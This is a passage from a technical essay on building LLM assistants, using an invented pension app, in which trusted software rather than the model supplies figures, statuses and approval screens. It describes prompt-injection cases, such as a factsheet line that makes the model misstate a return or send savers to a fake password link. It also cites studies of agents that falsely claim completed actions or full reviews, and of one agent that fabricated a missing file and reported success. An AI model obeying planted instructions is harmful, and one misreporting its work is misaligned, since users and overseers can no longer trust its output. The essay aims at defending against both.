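3. A logic solver, a program that tests whether statements are consistent with a set of rules, rejects any filter on a column that doesn't exist. It also rejects a category if the user's message doesn't contain the words for it.

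Suppose the model chooses "Suits" for a business meeting. The category is valid, so it passes the second stage, but the third stage rejects it because the user never typed "suits". In the pension app, a similar rule could block the one-year panel when the saver had asked about three years. The rule would also reject sensible interpretations, such as "Coats" for a user who typed "jackets", unless somebody had listed the two words as synonyms.

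The published rules check for filters the user didn't ask for, but not for requests the model left out. The dashboard has no column for occasions, so the phrase "for a business meeting" produces no filter, and the rules don't flag the omission.

If the filters pass, the software opens the filter panel and fills in the fields but never presses the Apply button. The user sees the filters in the dashboard's own controls and decides whether to apply them. Alviano and colleagues have not yet measured how often the assistant gets the filters right.

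### A model that handles text it cannot read

An action selector can't summarise an email, because no model in it ever reads one. The dual-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023 can, because a *quarantined* model without tools reads the outside text, while the *privileged* model, which has the tools, handles only variable names. The Controller, the ordinary software between them, stores the contents. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system takes four steps:

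1. The privileged model asks for the latest email and calls the result `$VAR1`.
2. The Controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The Controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the Controller inserts the summary on the screen.

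An instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that controls the tools. However, the Controller inserts `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` in the same way, even though `$VAR1` contains the email exactly as it arrived and `$VAR2` contains text that a language model wrote after reading possibly hostile input.

After calling the quarantined model to find the one-year return in a factsheet, the privileged model in the pension app might write "The fund returned $VAR2". If a hidden line in the factsheet makes the quarantined model answer 11%, the app shows the saver that false figure, even though the privileged model worked as intended and no tool was misused. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can control what the quarantined model writes.

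Checking the format of the answer doesn't solve this problem. Willison lets the privileged model see an answer if software can confirm it is one of a fixed set of categories, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest checking that an answer is a number. These checks stop the answer from carrying instructions to the other model, but a wrong answer such as "11" would still pass the number check.

The developer can record where each variable's value came from and display it as fact only if the source is trusted. CaMeL, a newer system covered in a later section, tracks the origin of its variables this way. Alternatively, the quarantined model could return only a location, such as a page and row in the factsheet, and the Controller could copy the figure from there, much as Deterministic Quoting does with passages.

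Actions have the same weakness. In another of the six patterns, the model commits to a plan before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the model plans to read the calendar and then email him. A malicious calendar entry can still change the body of the email, though not the recipient.

### Interface catalogues

An *interface catalogue* is a list of the components, such as cards and charts, that an app can draw. The model requests a component by name, and the app draws it. Ideally, the model sends only an identifier and a server supplies the contents. The current standards allow this but don't require it.

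A2UI (2025) is an open format for such requests. Version 0.9.1 is current, and 1.0 is a release candidate. The agent, meaning a language model together with the software that runs it, can request only components listed in the catalogue. Google's *Introducing A2UI* presents this restriction as a way to reduce the risk of an attacker injecting interface elements. A2UI's *Catalogs* explains that the agent never sends web code or executable scripts.

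The restriction applies to the kinds of component and says little about the words in them. In version 1.0, a text property can hold literal text, a link to a data field or a call to a function. An example in Genkit's *Generative UI (A2UI)*, part of the documentation for a framework for building AI apps, has the model write a weather report, "Sunny, 18C", directly into a text component. In the pension app, the model could write this:

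```
{ "id": "root", "component": "Text", "text": "1-year return: +11%" }
```

The message would pass A2UI's validation, which checks that the component exists and that its properties have the right types.

A link to a data field protects the saver only if ordinary code fills the field from the fund's record. The link resembles the references described in the previous section, but in A2UI the agent also sends the data that the link points to. If the model writes those messages, it can put 11 in the field and then link to it. Formatting functions can also make an invented value look more official. The sample flight card in A2UI's documentation accepts a typed fare, and `formatCurrency` would give a false fare the right currency symbol.

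A company can close these gaps by replacing the basic catalogue with its own. The pension company could leave out the general text component and define one that accepts only choices:

```
{ "id": "root", "component": "FundPerformance", "fundId": "F1", "period": "1y" }
```

The app's own code would then look up the return and write the label, and the model would have nowhere to put a sentence.

MCP Apps extends the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The protocol's project lists the 26 January 2026 version of MCP Apps as stable. According to the project's *MCP Apps Overview*, a company's server registers each screen in advance as a web page template, which the chat program can inspect before using it. When the model calls a tool, the chat program opens the template in an isolated frame and passes it the call's arguments and result.

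The template can display either the tool's result, which comes from the server, or the tool's arguments, which the model writes. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* suggests filling in a chart from the arguments while the model is still writing them. That may suit a drawing tool, but in a pension app it would let the model write the returns. A safer template would take only the fund's identifier from the arguments and fetch the figures itself, using a tool that the server hides from the model.

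ChatGPT supports MCP Apps and adds its own extensions through OpenAI's Apps SDK. OpenAI's *Reference* divides a tool's result into three fields. The model and the component both receive `content` and `structuredContent`, but only the component receives `_meta`. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, however, the model doesn't see `structuredContent` if `content` is also present. A company that wants to display a balance without showing it to the model should therefore use `_meta`, which both sources describe as hidden from the model.

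The table shows who can write each part of the screen.

| System | Labels and titles | Values | Chat text around the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2UI, basic catalogue | The model can write them | The model or ordinary code | Depends on the app |
| A2UI, custom catalogue that accepts only identifiers | The app | The app or its server | Depends on the app |
| MCP Apps | The server, unless its template displays the model's arguments | The server, with the same exception | The model |
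| OpenAI's Apps SDK | As in MCP Apps | As in MCP Apps, with `_meta` hidden from the model | The model |

The last column matters because the model can write an incorrect sentence beside a correct component. According to the Model Context Protocol's Python documentation, tools must return meaningful text for the model even when they also display a screen. OpenAI lets developers describe the component to the model to reduce redundant narration, but the model can still narrate. The saver could see +9% in the panel and "your fund gained 11%" underneath it.

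Lending Agent's *Hallucination* explains how this assistant for loan applications stores every legally regulated text under an identifier. The model outputs the identifier, and the software displays the stored text character for character. A separate program calculates the monthly payment and the total cost, which appear in a panel. The model also discusses these numbers in the chat, and if it misquotes one, the panel still shows the right figure. The developers accept this risk in ordinary conversation and regard the panel as the source of truth, but a customer who sees two different figures may not know which to believe.

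### Approving the actual call

A model's description of an action can differ from the action it then carries out. The model might write "I'll move your savings into the cheaper fund" but prepare a call that would move them into an expensive one. If the saver approved the action based on that sentence, the software would execute the call and put the savings in the expensive fund.

The software should therefore build the approval screen from the call itself. It takes the exact parameters it is about to send, looks up a readable name for each identifier and displays them in a fixed layout. When the saver approves the call, the software stores it and executes only that stored version. If the model changes anything afterwards, the software has to ask for approval again.

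Some actions contain text that the model had to write, such as an email. The approval screen then has to show the whole email, because a summary would be more model-written text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user could miss private data encoded in non-printing characters, so the software should remove such characters before it displays or sends anything. They also note that reviewing an action is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop screen.

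ChatGPT separates approval from the app's own display. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, since May 2026, when a call needs approval, the app's component has received the call's arguments only after the user approves. Since June, users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. Developers declare whether a tool might delete or overwrite data, so that ChatGPT can ask the user before running one that might. OpenAI warns that these declarations affect only how ChatGPT presents the call, and that the developer's server must still enforce its own rules.

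Frequent requests for approval can defeat their purpose. Willison expects users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions. A pension app should therefore open a performance panel without asking and save the approval screen for actions that move money.

### Precedents from payments

Banks faced a similar problem before language models, because malicious software on a customer's computer could display one payment and send another. The European Union has required *dynamic linking* since September 2019 to prevent this. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The provider must also protect the information it displays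 from tampering.

In Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard developed by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the shop's page supplies the payee, the amount and the payment card or account, and the browser shows them in a dialog that the page can't alter. The customer confirms with a fingerprint or another method, and the device signs data that include the same details. The bank can then check the signature and compare the signed details with the payment it has received. This comparison is necessary because the browser can't check whether the shop supplied the right details.

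Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies the idea to AI shopping assistants. When the customer is present, the merchant signs the exact contents and price of the basket, and the customer approves them on a trusted screen and signs too, creating a Cart Mandate. When the customer is away, the assistant relies on an Intent Mandate, signed earlier, which sets conditions for what it may buy. In the original version, this mandate includes the assistant's description of what the customer wants, which the customer confirms. The customer never sees the final basket, so the protection depends on how precise the conditions are and how carefully the customer reads the description.

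In all three systems, the party that proposes the payment doesn't control the final record of what the customer agreed to. A pension app can treat its model the way a browser treats a shop's page, letting it propose a transaction but not draw the dialog.

### Switching funds, step by step

Suppose the saver types "Move everything in this fund to the cheaper index fund." As elsewhere in the pension example, the funds and amounts are invented. The model selects an operation and fills in its parameters:

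```
switch_fund(from = "F1", to = "F7", units = "all")
```

The software confirms that the saver holds the first fund and that the pension plan offers the second. It reads the saver's holding, the latest price and the fees from the company's records, then builds the approval screen:

```
Switch funds

From             Growth Fund (annual fee 1.4%)
To               Index Fund (annual fee 0.3%)
Amount           4,000 units
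Estimated value  £12,000 at yesterday's price of £3.00
Switching fee    £15

[Confirm]        [Cancel]
```

The model wrote none of this text. The screen shows an estimated value because the units will be sold at the next day's price. The saver's approval therefore covers the two funds, the 4,000 units and the £15 fee. If the model then issues a call for a different fund, the earlier approval doesn't apply.

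When the saver presses Confirm, the app sends the order with a unique number. A screen called the *receipt* reports the outcome. It takes the order's status from the *system of record*, the database that holds the order's official state. At first the receipt shows "Order received, not yet completed." The next day the company sells the units at £2.98 each, raising £11,920, and deducts the fee. The receipt then shows "Completed: £11,905 invested in Index Fund."

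The connection might also fail before the ordering system replies. The app then shows "We could not confirm this switch" and uses the order number to look up what happened. Neither the saver nor the model can try again until the outcome is clear, because a second order could repeat the transaction. A model reporting in its own words might have written "Done!" at any of these stages. The next section covers this kind of error.

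The receipt also can't show whether the model understood the request. A plan might offer three index funds that are cheaper than the saver's current one. The model picks one, and the approval screen describes it accurately but leaves out the other two, one of which might charge only 0.1%. The developer can avoid this by having the software list every fund that fits the request and letting the saver choose.

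## Which false statements disappear, and which errors remain?

If the pension app's model can only open a prepared screen, every fact on that screen comes from the trusted source. Let S(r) be what the source returns for the reference r at the moment of the lookup, and let f be the company's code that formats it, for example by adding a percent sign. Every fact the saver reads is then f(S(r)) for some r that the source contains. The model chooses r but can't change S or f.

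This guarantee covers only the parts of the screen that the software draws, not any text the model writes under the panel. A fact inside the panel can still be false if somebody entered it wrongly in the record. It can also be true but irrelevant, such as a one-year return shown to a saver who asked about three years. Even a true and relevant fact can be insufficient on its own, since a saver who wants to know whether the fund did well needs the benchmark's 14% return as well as the fund's 9%.

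The value of the guarantee depends on how often a model would get the facts wrong if it wrote them itself.

### How often models misstate data in front of them

In a pension app, the model has the fund's record in its input, so the relevant hallucination tests are those that supply the data and check whether the reply agrees with it. Many hallucination tests instead ask a model to answer questions from memory, which makes them a poor guide to how the app will perform.

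Large models now make few mistakes on short records. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, to state sets of one to nine facts in one or a few sentences. Another language model graded the outputs and found unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of those from the two largest models and 3.6% to 12.8% of those from the three smallest, depending on whether the model took the facts to be real, fictional or altered. The figures combine four languages, including Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. Small models write it badly, so an app in English would probably do better. However, the grading model was somewhat more lenient than the human annotators on the outputs that both scored.

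Models make up more answers when they are given longer documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of invented facts and asked 35 open-weight models about things the documents didn't contain. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up an answer to 1.19% of these questions, and other strong models did so for 5–7%. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model that could accept that much text exceeded 10%. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. By contrast, a renderer asked about a fund that doesn't exist has no record to look up.

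Error rates are higher still in summaries of real articles, partly because a single unsupported claim counts against the whole summary. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and scores each summary with its own detector. When it introduced this test in late 2025, the best model hallucinated in 3.3% of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 each did so in more than 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro in 13.6%.

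Error rates are highest when a model has to draw conclusions. *GRACE* (2026) measures what share of the steps in a model's reasoning are unfaithful to the text it was given. The share averaged 23.8% for three mid-sized open-weight models and was 30.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Overreaching claims and misreadings of an argument were the most common inference errors, at 34.4% each.

These percentages count different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that strong models copy a fact from a short record much more reliably than they interpret it. *VERITYGATE* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It describes four automatic checks on a model's written account of structured evidence, including checks on names and numbers. After one chance to repair its text, a Claude Sonnet model still had 841 failing claims across 150 cases. All of them broke the rules about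 what type of claim the model could make, and only one also failed another check.

As with quotations, having software supply the figures prevents few accidental errors when a strong model works from a short record, but more when the documents are long. Errors are more common in the sentences around the figures, and these errors disappear only when the model no longer writes those sentences.

### Reports of actions that did not happen

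Even strong models often make false statements when they report what they did in a task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark. The models changed flights, handled returns and fixed phone problems, and after each conversation a program compared the database with the state it should have reached.

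The models failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these, or 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations, the closing message falsely claimed that an action had been completed. One airline assistant wrote that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. The share of failures with a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write reasons why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani found the false reports by searching for phrases such as "all set", and human labels agreed with the search in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

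Advani had a second model read each conversation to catch these reports, and all five models tested did poorly. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier did better, at 0.83. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false reports, but half of the conversations they read would be false alarms. A receipt that takes its status from the system of record doesn't need a detector, because the word "refunded" appears only if the database contains a refund.

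In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and to state how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the log of what the model had opened. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model.

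Even by this lenient standard, the models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 8 of its 100 runs but didn't mention the unread files in 54. Claude Opus 5 admitted leaving files unread in 25 runs, falsely claimed a complete review in 36, and never left the unread files unmentioned.

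Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Runs in which the agent falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs in which it opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading and warn against applying their rates to all work by AI agents.

Rates in other tests and studies are lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Anthropic tests whether its models honestly summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5 4.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 3.7%. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs in the test by Smyth and colleagues, so a model's good score on one kind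 of report is weak evidence that it will report honestly on another.

Software could also write the statement about coverage by counting the opened files in the log and displaying, for example, "Files opened: 31 of 48". This would remove the false claim of completeness, but the model could still skim the files. In 17.8% of the runs where the model opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

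### What each level of authorship removes

A model that writes free text can make every error in the table. The other columns show what happens at each stricter level.

| Error | Free text checked by software | Text with references | Fixed templates | Whole views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure that no record contains | Mostly blocked | Removed if the renderer rejects typed numbers | Removed | Removed |
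| A real figure under the wrong name | Remains | Remains | Removed if slots are strict | Removed |
| "Your switch is complete" when it isn't | Remains | Remains | Remains if the model picks the template | Removed if the status comes from the system of record |
| An invented promise | Remains | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| A planted link | Remains unless software filters links | Remains unless software filters links | Removed | Removed |
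| An error in the source | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| An accurate answer to a different question | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

False reports of actions are easy to overlook when the model chooses among prewritten sentences. Suppose a company's writers write "Your switch is complete" and "We could not complete your switch", and let the model choose between them. The model can no longer invent a status in its own words, but it can still pick the wrong sentence. The company's code should choose the sentence instead, based on the order's recorded status.

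A model restricted to templates or views can't make up a refund rule, as Air Canada's chatbot in effect did. But it can still show a real promise to a customer who doesn't qualify. For example, it might show a younger saver a fee waiver that applies only to savers over 60. The software can prevent this by checking the saver's age before it gives the model that template.

A fund's factsheet might contain a hidden instruction for the model to send savers to a web address to "confirm" their passwords. A model that writes sentences can copy the address into its reply, and using references for figures does not prevent this. The developer can treat links the same way as figures, by removing every address the model types and accepting only identifiers from the company's own list, such as `link.fees_page`. A model that can only open views cannot write an address, but if one of those views displays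 the factsheet itself, the saver may still read the planted instruction.

### Wrong fields and wrong definitions

In text with references, the model can still refer to the wrong field, such as a subtotal when the user asked for the total. GPT-4 chose an unsuitable field for only 0.48% of its references in the SymGen experiment, but small rates add up in a long reply. If errors are independent, a reply with ten references has this chance of containing at least one wrong field:

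1 − (1 − 0.0048)¹⁰ ≈ 4.7%

Current models probably choose better.

A wrong definition causes a false answer even if the model chooses perfectly. Users asked Wilger's assistant how many items were overdue. It called the right tool and referred to the right field, but the tool counted every item whose due date had passed, including finished and cancelled ones. If ten items were past their due dates, but six were finished and one was cancelled, the assistant would report ten overdue items instead of three, even though every reference would resolve.

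The tool had one definition of "overdue" and the model had to reconstruct another, until Wilger's team moved the definition into a single function used by both the tool and the list of permitted formulas. In the pension app, "return" could similarly mean before or after fees. If the database stored the figure before the 1.4% fee, the panel would show 9% when savers had earned about 7.5%.

A wrong definition in the trusted software gives every user the same wrong answer, whereas a model's mistake may appear in one reply and not the next. This consistency makes the wrong answer look reliable, but it also means a developer who finds the error can correct every future reply with one change.

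### A failed lookup that looks like zero

In a worse case that Wilger describes, a tool fails, the assistant receives the failure as 0, and the model writes "good news, everything's on track" around that number. The 0 came from the tool, so the software has no basis for rejecting it.

A missing value usually becomes a false one through ordinary code written to keep a program running. A developer may have the software substitute zero whenever a lookup fails or a value is missing. If a pension app's request for the annual fee timed out, the saver would read "Annual fee: 0%" on an official-looking panel. Reference substitution would print this zero, and Proof-Carrying Numbers would mark it as verified if the claim it checks against contained the same zero.

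A lookup should return either a value or an explicit error, never a default number, and the renderer should withhold the result when it receives an error. Then "0 overdue items" appears only when a successful count returns zero. Restricting the model to choosing views also removes the reassuring sentence, but a false zero alone could still mislead the saver.

### Stale, corrupted and one-sided sources

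Records go out of date. If the company's price feed stopped three weeks ago, the panel still shows a return of 9%, although the market may have fallen since. The renderer can take the figure's date from the same record and print it beside the figure, so the saver can at least see how old it is. It can also omit any return older than a set limit.

Models can corrupt a trusted source. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent whose download tool fails. The agent makes up the contents of the missing file, saves them under the expected name and reports success. If a quotation system trusts the folder that holds this file, a later reply can quote the invented text word for word. The designer therefore has to control who can write to the trusted source, as well as what the model can write on the screen. Statuses need the same control, because a database field filled in by a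 helper agent is still model-written text. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the helper agents it directs without verifying them.

When trusted software supplies the facts, the model can't correct errors in the source. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately altered some of the facts they gave to models, and one record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The researchers counted this as an error because the model had been told to use only the supplied data. A renderer would have printed 2013. Such corrections seem to be rare, since altering the facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. They are also risky, because a model that silently corrects mistakes may also change a fact that is surprising but true. A safer design lets the model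 report suspicious records to staff.

Some sources are unreliable because their authors have something to sell. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tested seven models on 31 cases from a benchmark for qualifying sales leads (deciding which potential customers are worth pursuing). A sales pitch misled every model in at least 87% of the cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max got all but one wrong. A more structured procedure recovered between 81% and 90% of them. With so few cases, the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. The finding suggests that a system that displays accurate quotations could still lend the authority of the company running it to a seller's claims. A pension company should probably exclude the funds' marketing from its trusted source, or label each passage with its author.

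### A correct answer to a different question

A model can also choose an operation that runs correctly but answers a different question from the one the user asked. This risk grows with the number of operations and is greatest when the model writes its own database queries. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL because SQL is the standard language for querying databases.

Suppose the saver holds only the invented fund and asks, "How many of my funds lost money last year?" The model might write this query:

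```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM my_funds WHERE return_3y < 0;
```

The saver asked about one year, but the query covers three. The database correctly returns 1, because the fund lost 4% over three years. The right answer to the saver's question is 0. Software that compares the screen with the query's result would not detect the error.

Text-to-SQL benchmarks commonly score *execution accuracy*. Evaluators run the model's query and a human-written reference query on the same database, and they mark the model's query wrong if the results differ. They would mark the query above wrong. If the model had used the five-year return, they would have marked its query correct because its answer, 0, would have matched the reference result, even though the period was still wrong. A reasonable query can also be marked wrong when the question is ambiguous. "Last year" might mean the past twelve months or the previous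 calendar year, and the reference query can follow only one reading. Execution accuracy is therefore an imperfect estimate of how often users get an answer to the wrong question.

Actions can be measured similarly in the customer-service conversations that Advani studied, because tau2-bench compares the final state of the database with the expected one. The database ended in the wrong state in 22% of airline conversations, 22% of retail ones and 11% of telecom ones. These rates are an upper limit on wrong choices, because they include conversations in which the model gave up or handed the customer to a person. A receipt would have told each customer what had happened, but many would still not have received the refund or flight change they wanted.

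Users can catch some of these errors if the screen shows which question it answers. A prepared panel does this with its title, "1-year return". When the model writes a query, code can build the label from the query itself, such as "Funds with a negative 3-year return: 1". If the model writes the label, it may repeat the saver's question above the wrong number.

### Exact sentences that give a false account

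Errors can also arise when correct items are combined. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied *extractive* summaries, which are made entirely of sentences or fragments copied from the original. They ran 16 systems on 100 news articles, and four people with training in the field labelled the resulting 1,600 summaries. Although every word came from the source, 484 of the summaries (30.3%) had at least one of five problems, and some had more than one.

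| Problem | What happens | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "he" now refers to the wrong thing | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word refers to nothing, or its meaning is unclear | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A connecting word or fragment creates a false link | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A word such as "but" has lost the text it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
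| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) |

One of the articles, about Mount Everest, reported that most climbers fail to reach the summit but that they leave behind thousands of pounds of trash. It went on to say that "that's why" a team from the Indian army planned to climb the mountain and collect waste. One system copied the sentence about failed climbers and the one about the army but left out the part about trash between them, so in its summary the army seems to be going because most climbers fail.

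Another system worked with sentence fragments. It put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests that they died collecting litter. According to the article, they died trying to climb the peak.

The headline figure can overstate the danger of copying, because most of the affected summaries were incomplete or ambiguous. Only about 5% contained a false reference or a false link, the two kinds of error that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite an earlier study of the same news collection, which found that the article didn't support about 30% of the summaries that models had written in their own words. Copying therefore seems to have removed most outright falsehoods but left many summaries that a reader could misunderstand.

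The 16 systems predate ChatGPT, some by many years. A current model would probably detect many of the dangling words. But choosing sufficient passages is still difficult, as the 2026 test on medical guidelines showed.

The study also shows the importance of *granularity*, the size of the smallest item the model may select. The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article, so it kept neighbouring sentences together. The two with the most problems picked the sentences or fragments that best matched a human-written summary. In the pension app, a factsheet might read "The annual fee is 1.4%. This is well above average." If the model may select single sentences, it can place "This is well above average" after a sentence about the fund's 9% return, so that "this" seems to refer to the return. Requiring the model to select whole paragraphs keeps "this" next to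 the fee it describes.

Larger passages don't help with the 79 summaries in the last row, which misled readers even though they had no dangling or misplaced words. One left readers thinking that football players and professional wrestlers had won a contest by eating 13 pounds of steak. These cases are also hard to detect automatically. The researchers built a program to find all five problems, and its check for incomplete discourse correlated at 0.61 with the human labels. Its check for biased selection, which compared the emotional tone of the summary with that of the article, correlated at only 0.14 with the labels for misleading summaries.

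## In theory, how far can a choice among true items mislead?

The misleading news summaries came from software that had no stake in what readers concluded. A model that chooses among true items might steer readers towards a particular conclusion because of its training or an injected instruction. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, using theoretical models of a seller who can withhold information but cannot lie. How far the seller can mislead a buyer depends largely on what the buyer knows about the withheld information.

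### How silence can give everything away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "There are at least three apples in the box", but may not say anything false.

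Suppose every number is equally likely and no seller says anything. Buyers would then pay for 50 apples, the average. But the silence wouldn't last:

1. A seller with 100 apples gets paid for only 50, so that seller labels the box.
2. Buyers realise that an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, and now pay for 49.5. A seller with 99 gains by labelling the box too.
3. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on, until only an empty box has no label.

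Economists call this *unravelling*, and it also happens when sellers make vague statements. If a seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that the quality is exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Milgrom points out that the proof relies on the strong assumption that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

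A saver who reasoned like Grossman's buyers could not be misled by the pension app's one-year panel. On seeing "+9%" and no benchmark, the saver would correctly conclude that the benchmark had done better and that the missing three-year return was bad. But to reason this way, the saver has to know that the app holds these figures and suspect that something chose which ones to show.

### How silence can hide bad news

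Company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would cost the company nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains this by dropping the assumption that everyone knows the manager has news. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news, so managers disclose only some of what they know.

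The apple box shows how this works. Suppose half of all sellers never counted their apples and can't prove it. A silent seller then either doesn't know the number or knows that it is low. Let t be the number of apples that buyers expect in an unlabelled box. Sellers who know they have fewer than t stay silent, so t must satisfy

t = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (t/100)].

The numerator adds the apples expected from sellers who didn't count to those from sellers hiding a low number, and the denominator is the share of sellers who stay silent. The solution is about 41, so a seller with ten apples can stay silent and get paid for 41. Buyers are right about silent sellers on average, but they overpay every seller who is hiding a low number.

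Savers are probably in a similar position. A benchmark might be missing from a panel because the company has no such figure, the designers ran out of room, or the model chose a panel without one. A renderer that fails closed by leaving a blank adds another innocent explanation, because a failed lookup then looks the same as a figure the model left out. A warning such as "Benchmark unavailable" avoids this ambiguity.

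*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how unravelling can also fail because the seller doesn't know what the audience would count as good news. A fund's high risk might attract one saver and put off another, so neither can infer much when the seller leaves it out.

Even when readers know what the sender holds, they still have to draw the sceptical conclusion. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may learn everything from a single interested party. Competition between several parties doesn't generally protect an unsophisticated decision maker, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. A rival pension company would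 gladly tell the saver about the benchmark's 14%, but a saver using one company's app hears only from that company.

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A sceptical customer would wonder which comparisons the salesman left out, while a trusting one would just read the chart. The next section covers experiments on how sceptical people are in practice.

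### The best three of twenty

A screen has limited room, so a model must leave things out even when it has no reason to hide them. Milgrom studied this case by supposing that a buyer can take in only k of a salesman's N observations. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and a buyer who expects this assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

A buyer who doesn't expect it can go badly wrong. Suppose a company offers 20 invented funds whose managers have no skill, so that each fund's true average result relative to its benchmark is zero. In any one year, the results vary independently around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 20 such results is on average 1.87, the second best 1.41 and the third best 1.13. A screen that shows these three gives an average of

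(1.87 + 1.41 + 1.13) / 3 ≈ 1.47,

or about one and a half standard deviations above the truth. If the standard deviation is four percentage points, the three funds appear to have beaten their benchmarks by nearly six points. Every figure on the screen is correct.

A statistically trained reader could be fooled too. The average of three results picked at random has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58, so 1.47 is about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A reader who thought these were the only three funds would calculate that luck alone produces an average that far from zero about once in 90 times.

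To correct for the selection, the reader has to know how many results there were to choose from. The average of the best three is inflated by about 0.55 standard deviations if the company had five funds and by about 2.2 if it had 100, but the three rows on the screen look the same in both cases. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how many results the seller has, but did not pursue it. Software could give the reader this number by adding a line such as "3 of 20 funds, highest returns first".

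### One true anecdote

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) examines a sender who can pass on only one true item. In one example, an investor is deciding how much to put into a mutual fund. The right amount depends on the future of the economy, but the investor has no expertise and relies on facts picked by politicians, newspapers or analysts, such as one sector's job growth that quarter.

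In their model, the sender has n anecdotes, each equal to the truth θ plus random noise. The sender cares about the truth but wants the receiver's action to be somewhat higher or lower than the receiver does. Both know the size of this difference, D.

A rational receiver who knows that the sender's anecdotes are too high by β on average subtracts β and gets an estimate that is right on average. The sender therefore can't shift the receiver's average belief, but is still tempted to try. The sender picks the anecdote closest to a target that lies r above the sender's own best estimate of θ. Extreme anecdotes are scarce, so the closest one tends to fall short of the target. The two sides reach equilibrium when the average shortfall equals their difference in preferences:

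r − β = D.

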